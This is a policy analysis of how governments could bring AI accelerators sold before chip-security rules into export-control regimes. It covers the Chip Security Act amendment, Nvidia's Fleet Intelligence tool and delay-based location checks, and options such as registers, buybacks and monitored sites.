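| Yearly gain from algorithms (*e*) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Old stock remaining after three years | 73% | 97% | 42% |
| Share of the total | 2.7% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Work it can do (original = 1) | 20 | 22 | 10 |

The share is small in every case, and uncertainty about losses changes it by only a factor of about two. The last row is much less certain. Across the confidence interval of Ho and colleagues, old chips with 1% losses could do 6 to 140 times their original work after three years. At the slower rate of 1.5, they could do about 3.4 times as much.

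### Relative advantage or a fixed danger

Which row matters depends on what the restriction is meant to prevent. Suppose a government wants to keep a rival from leading in AI. The rival owns 10,000 old H100s and cannot get more, while the leading developer starts with 100,000 and expands its computing power 2.6-fold each year. After three years, the rival's computing power has fallen from 10% of the leader's to about 0.6%. Better algorithms do not change this ratio if both sides can use them. A government with this aim could exempt old chips without weakening the restriction much, because the leader's growth would soon make them insignificant.

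Suppose that the government fears one particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, and that developing it takes 100,000 H100s at the cut-off. With 1% losses and the central estimate of algorithmic progress, the owner of 10,000 chips would have enough in a little over two years (confidence interval 1.4 to 3.9 years), or in about 5.6 years at the slower rate. New chips elsewhere do not change these times. Goodman and colleagues made the same observation about military problems in the 1990s, when governments kept raising the thresholds for controlled computers.

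For a fixed danger, the old stock becomes more of a concern over time unless chip losses outpace algorithmic progress. The work the stock can do grows whenever (1 − *w*) × *e* is greater than 1. To prevent that growth, owners would have to lose more than 64% of their chips each year if *e* is 2.8, or about a third if *e* is 1.5. Even if every chip failed at exactly six years old, the stock could do the most work shortly before the last chips failed.

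Many dangers fall between these two cases. An attacker's old chips may become good enough to find a flaw in today's software, but by then defenders may have used newer chips to find and repair it. The danger then depends more on relative advantage, as long as defenders install the repairs. Hospitals and water companies that run old software for years would still be exposed to a capability that the leading developers had long surpassed.

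## AI accelerators shipped without governance features

A government worried about one dangerous capability has to update the old accelerators, track them or take them out of use, because it can't wait for newer chips to make them insignificant. Its options depend on what each generation of chip can already do and what power the government has over the owners.

### Which chips would count as old

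The world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's figures. The legacy stock will be larger by the time any rule applies, because sales continue while officials write it. The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to issue its requirement. If the act becomes law at the end of 2026, the department takes the full year, and total computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold during that year would provide about 62% of the total when the requirement takes effect.

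The delay matters less than you would think from these numbers, because most chips sold in 2027 will probably belong to generations that can already attest their identity.

### What each generation can do

| Chips | Run Nvidia's monitoring software | Attest through that software | What a secure location check would probably need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace (A100, L40) | Yes, since version 1.4 | No | New hardware, or inspections instead |
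| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No | A software or firmware update |
| Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes | Software that times signed replies |
| AMD, Google and Amazon chips | No | No | Separate work by each maker |
| Huawei chips | No | No | Cooperation from Huawei and China |

The software in the table is Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service that Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. Although it originally rejected A100s, its release notes show that version 1.4 added them, so owners of Nvidia's older data-centre chips can now report what they have. But the chip doesn't sign an A100's report, and someone who controls the server could make the software report a false identity.

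The "No" for Hopper seems to reflect Nvidia's choice of what to support more than the limits of the hardware. Nvidia's installation instructions, *DEB Installation*, restrict attestation within the service to Blackwell and newer chips. But a 2025 Transformer article, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes a successful demonstration of location checks on Hopper H100s. It also cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, who found in Nvidia's documentation that the processors already contain the necessary key. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025, so retrofitting would achieve the most with this generation.

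Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimate that a firmware update for this purpose might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. A major chip redesign usually takes two to three years. The cost estimate seems low if it is meant to cover the time owners spend testing the update on thousands of busy servers, but even ten times that amount would be trivial compared with the price of the chips. By Shavell's test, there is little economic reason to exempt Hopper chips from an update. The case for exempting the A100 is stronger, because that chip predates the confidential-computing functions that Nvidia introduced with the H100 and probably cannot sign a reply as securely.

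Google and Amazon keep most of their accelerators in their own data centres, so each company could account for a large fleet without any new chip features. AMD, like Nvidia, sells to outside customers, and officials would have to establish what each model of AMD chip can be used to prove.

### How a delay-based check works

The chip needs a private key that never leaves it, and the maker needs a record of the matching public key. The check then has four steps:

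1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server uses the public key to confirm which chip replied, and uses the elapsed time to calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
4. Other landmarks repeat the check, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

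The server calculates the chip's maximum possible distance using the speed of light, although signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of that speed. This overstates how far away the chip could be, but nobody can cheat by finding a faster route.

Every millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 150 kilometres to the radius, unless the server can safely subtract that time. The landmark servers therefore need to be fairly close to the chips. IAPS estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The H100 demonstration used servers that Google already rents out, which suggests the cost could be lower. Satellite positioning would not replace the landmark servers, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach chips inside a data centre.

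Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. Location also doesn't show who is using the chip, because a Chinese company can rent an accelerator in Malaysia over the internet.

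### What an owner can avoid by refusing

An owner can delay a chip's reply to a location check, which makes the chip look farther away and the result inconclusive, but cannot speed the reply up. The owner can also ignore the check altogether, since the chip works normally without it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes how the owner downloads the monitoring program, creates an enrolment code and runs a command to connect each server. The program only reads data, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a chip it found in China, as Tom's Hardware points out.

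A voluntary check therefore mostly confirms the location of chips that nobody has smuggled. It becomes more useful when officials know which chips should report and can investigate those that don't. Suppose a million chips abroad must report each month, and 98% do. The other 20,000 fail to report because of repairs, storage or network faults. If a smuggler diverts 2,400 chips, as in the Malaysian case that CNAS described, that number rises to about 22,400. Officials still can't tell which of those chips were smuggled, but they have far fewer places to visit than if they had to check all one million.

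### What the Chip Security Act would cover

Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version of the act in the US House of Representatives on 28 June 2026, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips when someone exports them, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. US export law defines such a transfer as a change in the end use or end user. The requirement would apply to chips of any age, but only if they are exported, re-exported or transferred after the rule takes effect.

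| What happens to an existing chip | Treatment under the June amendment |
|---|---|
| It stays in the United States | No requirement |
| Its owner exports it from the United States | It needs a mechanism |
| It stays abroad with the same user and use | No mechanism, but Commerce may verify and record it |
| It moves between foreign countries or to a new user abroad | It needs a mechanism |

This is similar to the state laws that let people keep old assault weapons but not transfer them, except that a chip's owner can still sell it once it has a mechanism. The requirement would gradually reach old chips as cloud companies sold them. It would not reach a chip that an honest owner kept until it failed, and smugglers would ignore it.

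The mechanism can be outside the chip. Regular inspections of a data centre would count, as would attestations from a US-headquartered company that it controls its chips and can account for all of them. An A100 could comply through inspection even if it could never sign a timed reply. Owners would not have to scrap old hardware, but inspections provide much weaker evidence between visits.

Commerce could also keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and verify the ownership and location of a chip that "has been exported", which appears to include chips sent abroad before the act. But the duty to supply information for the record applies to people involved with a chip "being exported", so it is less clear that the act would require the foreign owner of a chip already abroad to provide it. Commerce would still have its existing powers under export law.

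Nothing in the amendment may be read to "direct" the commerce secretary to require a location feature that needs physical changes to a chip, to require a kill switch, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. This is weaker than the ban on mandatory hardware changes that some accounts describe, because a secretary might still try to do any of the three under other powers.

Commerce would have 210 days to report on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. The first requirement could use only techniques that were feasible when the act became law. Officials would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two years after that to require them. If the act passes at the end of 2026, a stronger requirement might not arrive until the end of 2030. It would again apply only when a chip moved, so chips that met the first standard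 would become a new legacy stock.

The act had not become law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final defence bill. Congressional leaders had not yet published the bill's text, and both chambers still had to pass it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Her sources said the measures had changed little, and her summary mentions a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the option of complying through inspections has probably survived.

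### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud providers

On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Owners could use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

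Nvidia's leverage comes from its control over future supply. It had already made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian companies that want to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, and partners get preferred access to scarce chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, sales chief of a reseller with a Malaysian hub, as saying that the company will install the newly required tool if this helps its customers get approval to buy. Such approval matters more now that a new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Nvidia lacks this leverage over a shell company that has already received its chips and doesn't plan to order more.

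The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, which is about 1.4% of the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 and a smaller share of those shipped by now. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or which chip generations it covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusing.

It is also unclear how the tool will establish location in an audit. In version 1.1, the owner sorted machines into "compute zones" such as data centres or countries, so the tool displayed whatever location the owner had entered. In later versions the monitoring program controls these zones, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has developed a way to estimate location from network delays. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has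 not specified which method auditors will rely on.

Since version 1.5, an owner can download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature shows that nobody has altered the report since Nvidia issued it, but not that the report includes every chip. An operator with 1,000 servers could enrol 900 and obtain a valid report on those, which nuclear inspectors would call a correct but incomplete declaration.

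### Objections to location checks

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry group, asked Congress to reconsider the act's tracking requirements, which they thought could cost too much and fail to achieve their purpose. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. The June 2026 amendment partly meets that request by requiring an assessment and public consultation before the rule. Nvidia's decision to impose its own tool on foreign customers weakens the argument that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that a secure version is ready.

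The competitive objection is that foreign buyers will distrust American chips that report on them and buy from Huawei instead. Transformer replies that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. Huawei may catch up, but the amendment would let officials waive its requirements if foreign chips without such mechanisms became a serious competitive problem. It would also have them consider whether countries could receive more chips if the chips had these mechanisms. Buyers like Rudometkin's customers may accept tracking in return for easier access, so the effect on sales probably depends on whether Washington offers them that deal.

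Chinese authorities raised security concerns in 2025, and Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or hidden access. A delay-based check needs neither, which addresses the fear that Washington could shut chips down. But any added software can contain flaws that attackers exploit. Version 1.2 of Nvidia's monitoring software, for example, fixed several weaknesses in how it checked secure connections.

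A timed reply reveals little more than a chip's identity and rough distance. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy each chip is and how much power it uses, and version 1.1 kept the data for a year by default. A competitor or spy with access to this data might be able to tell when a company began a large training run. A government that only wants to know whether chips are in China doesn't need this information.

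### Registering the chips that already exist

An accelerator register would have some advantages over the machine gun register. Makers already give each chip a serial number and know when they made it, and a few large companies hold much of the stock, so it would be hard to pass off a chip made in 2028 as one from 2024. Closing the register would also cause less scarcity than the 1986 freeze did, because buyers could still get new chips with the required features.

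The main difficulty is getting a complete list at the start. American officials have no direct authority over most foreign owners, and owners who bought smuggled chips would not come forward. Connecticut and New York had trouble getting residents to register assault weapons even though the states could prosecute those who didn't. If the purchasing rules let Nvidia sell new chips only to companies that had registered their old ones, honest buyers would have a strong reason to comply.

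Even with a register, an owner could report a working chip as scrapped and then sell it. If 1% of chips were replaced each year, a million registered chips would produce 10,000 genuine scrap reports annually, and another 2,400 false ones might go unnoticed. To make this harder, officials could require owners to return dead chips or destroy them in front of a witness. They would also need better data than early versions of Nvidia's tool supplied. Version 1.3 fixed an error that had given some GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers, and duplicate records had also made the machine gun register unreliable for counting.

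A full list of where the world's accelerators are would be valuable to thieves, saboteurs and foreign intelligence services. Officials could reduce this risk by recording only the owner and country for each chip and leaving exact addresses with the owner until an inspection. The June amendment requires them to work out how to share data securely and respect other countries' privacy laws, but it also authorises a central record of each chip's location and user.

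### Estimating the stock from sales records

If owners will not declare their chips, officials can start with production figures, as nuclear inspectors did in South Africa. Outsiders such as Epoch AI estimate how many chips of a given type a company has sold by dividing its revenue from them by an estimated price. Huang reported roughly $100 billion of Hopper sales, which would imply 5 million GPUs at an average price of $20,000 but 3.3 million at $30,000. The difference of 1.7 million chips is many times what a frontier developer uses for one training run.

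Governments could do much better with the makers' own records of serial numbers and shipments. They could check these against the output of the few factories that make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory. This evidence is newer and more detailed than South Africa's was. But US export rules generally require companies to keep records for only five years, so companies may already be discarding their records of the first A100 exports.

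Even in accurate production figures, a small percentage error can be larger than the amount that matters, as with the American plutonium stock. An error of 1% on 4 million Hopper GPUs is 40,000 chips, almost 20 times the number that DeepSeek reported using for the final training run of its V3 model.

Production records also give the number of chips but not their locations. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, while authorities believe billions of dollars of hardware reached Chinese buyers. Electricity use could help narrow the search, as it did in South Africa. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. A load that large is noticeable, but it does not reveal whether the chips were smuggled.

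Makers may object that shipment records reveal customers and prices to competitors. This objection is weaker than the one against live tracking, because officials could keep the records confidential and would learn nothing about what anyone computes.

### Withholding updates, parts and repairs

Withholding updates would put less pressure on accelerator owners than withholding refrigerant or servicing did on owners of older equipment, because a chip can keep running without updates.

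Repairs may give more leverage, given the high failure rates IBM reported. But an owner could take parts from broken servers, and many smuggled chips probably already run without official service. Withholding repairs would therefore mostly affect lawful owners who had not yet installed a governance feature, and it might persuade them to install one, much as the prospect of new chips persuades neoclouds.

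Security is the main objection to withholding updates. An unpatched server is easier for criminals or foreign agents to break into, and they could steal the AI models on it or use its chips themselves. A government could avoid most of this harm by giving everyone security fixes and reserving performance improvements, warranties and spare parts for chips that report. This would weaken the pressure on owners, but withholding security fixes would work against the rule's purpose of keeping accelerators out of the wrong hands.

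### Buying chips back or gathering them at monitored sites

A buyback would work best for chips that cannot accept an update. The A100 is the obvious candidate because it is the oldest model still in wide use and its rental value is falling. Collection would be easier than in the Australian and New Zealand gun buybacks, which had to reach hundreds of thousands of homes, because a few cloud companies could hand over many of the A100s. But a buyback attracts owners who value the money more than the item. A developer who cannot lawfully buy newer chips would have a strong reason to keep old ones, so payments might mainly remove chips that nobody was worried about.

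Some proposals for an international agreement would go further. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would have countries locate their AI chips and gather any group more powerful than about 16 H100s in facilities that inspectors can monitor. It would cover existing chips as well as future sales, because its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Such an agreement would resemble nuclear safeguards, and large data centres would not have to move their chips because inspectors could come to them.

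Inspectors would still need to know whether a country had declared everything. Someone could split 2,400 chips into 150 groups of 16, each drawing only about 11 kilowatts before cooling, and hide them in ordinary buildings. Slow connections between the groups would make it difficult to train a large model, but each group could still run a capable one. Inspectors can also mistake dummy servers for real ones. US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro used dummy servers to help conceal the diversion of about $2.5 billion of hardware to China. Asking each chip for a signed reply would expose an empty case, but the chips that would most need inspection cannot sign.

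Companies would worry that inspectors might steal their models or pass secrets to foreign rivals. If the treaty only limits where chips are, inspectors could address that concern by counting chips and verifying signatures without seeing any computation. A treaty that also limits training would require evidence of what the chips are doing, and no chip in the existing stock was designed to supply that to a foreign inspector. Countries would also compete less equally if only some gathered their chips, so this approach depends on agreement between at least the United States and China. The US can impose an export rule without China's consent, but the rule can't make Chinese owners bring their chips to an inspected site.
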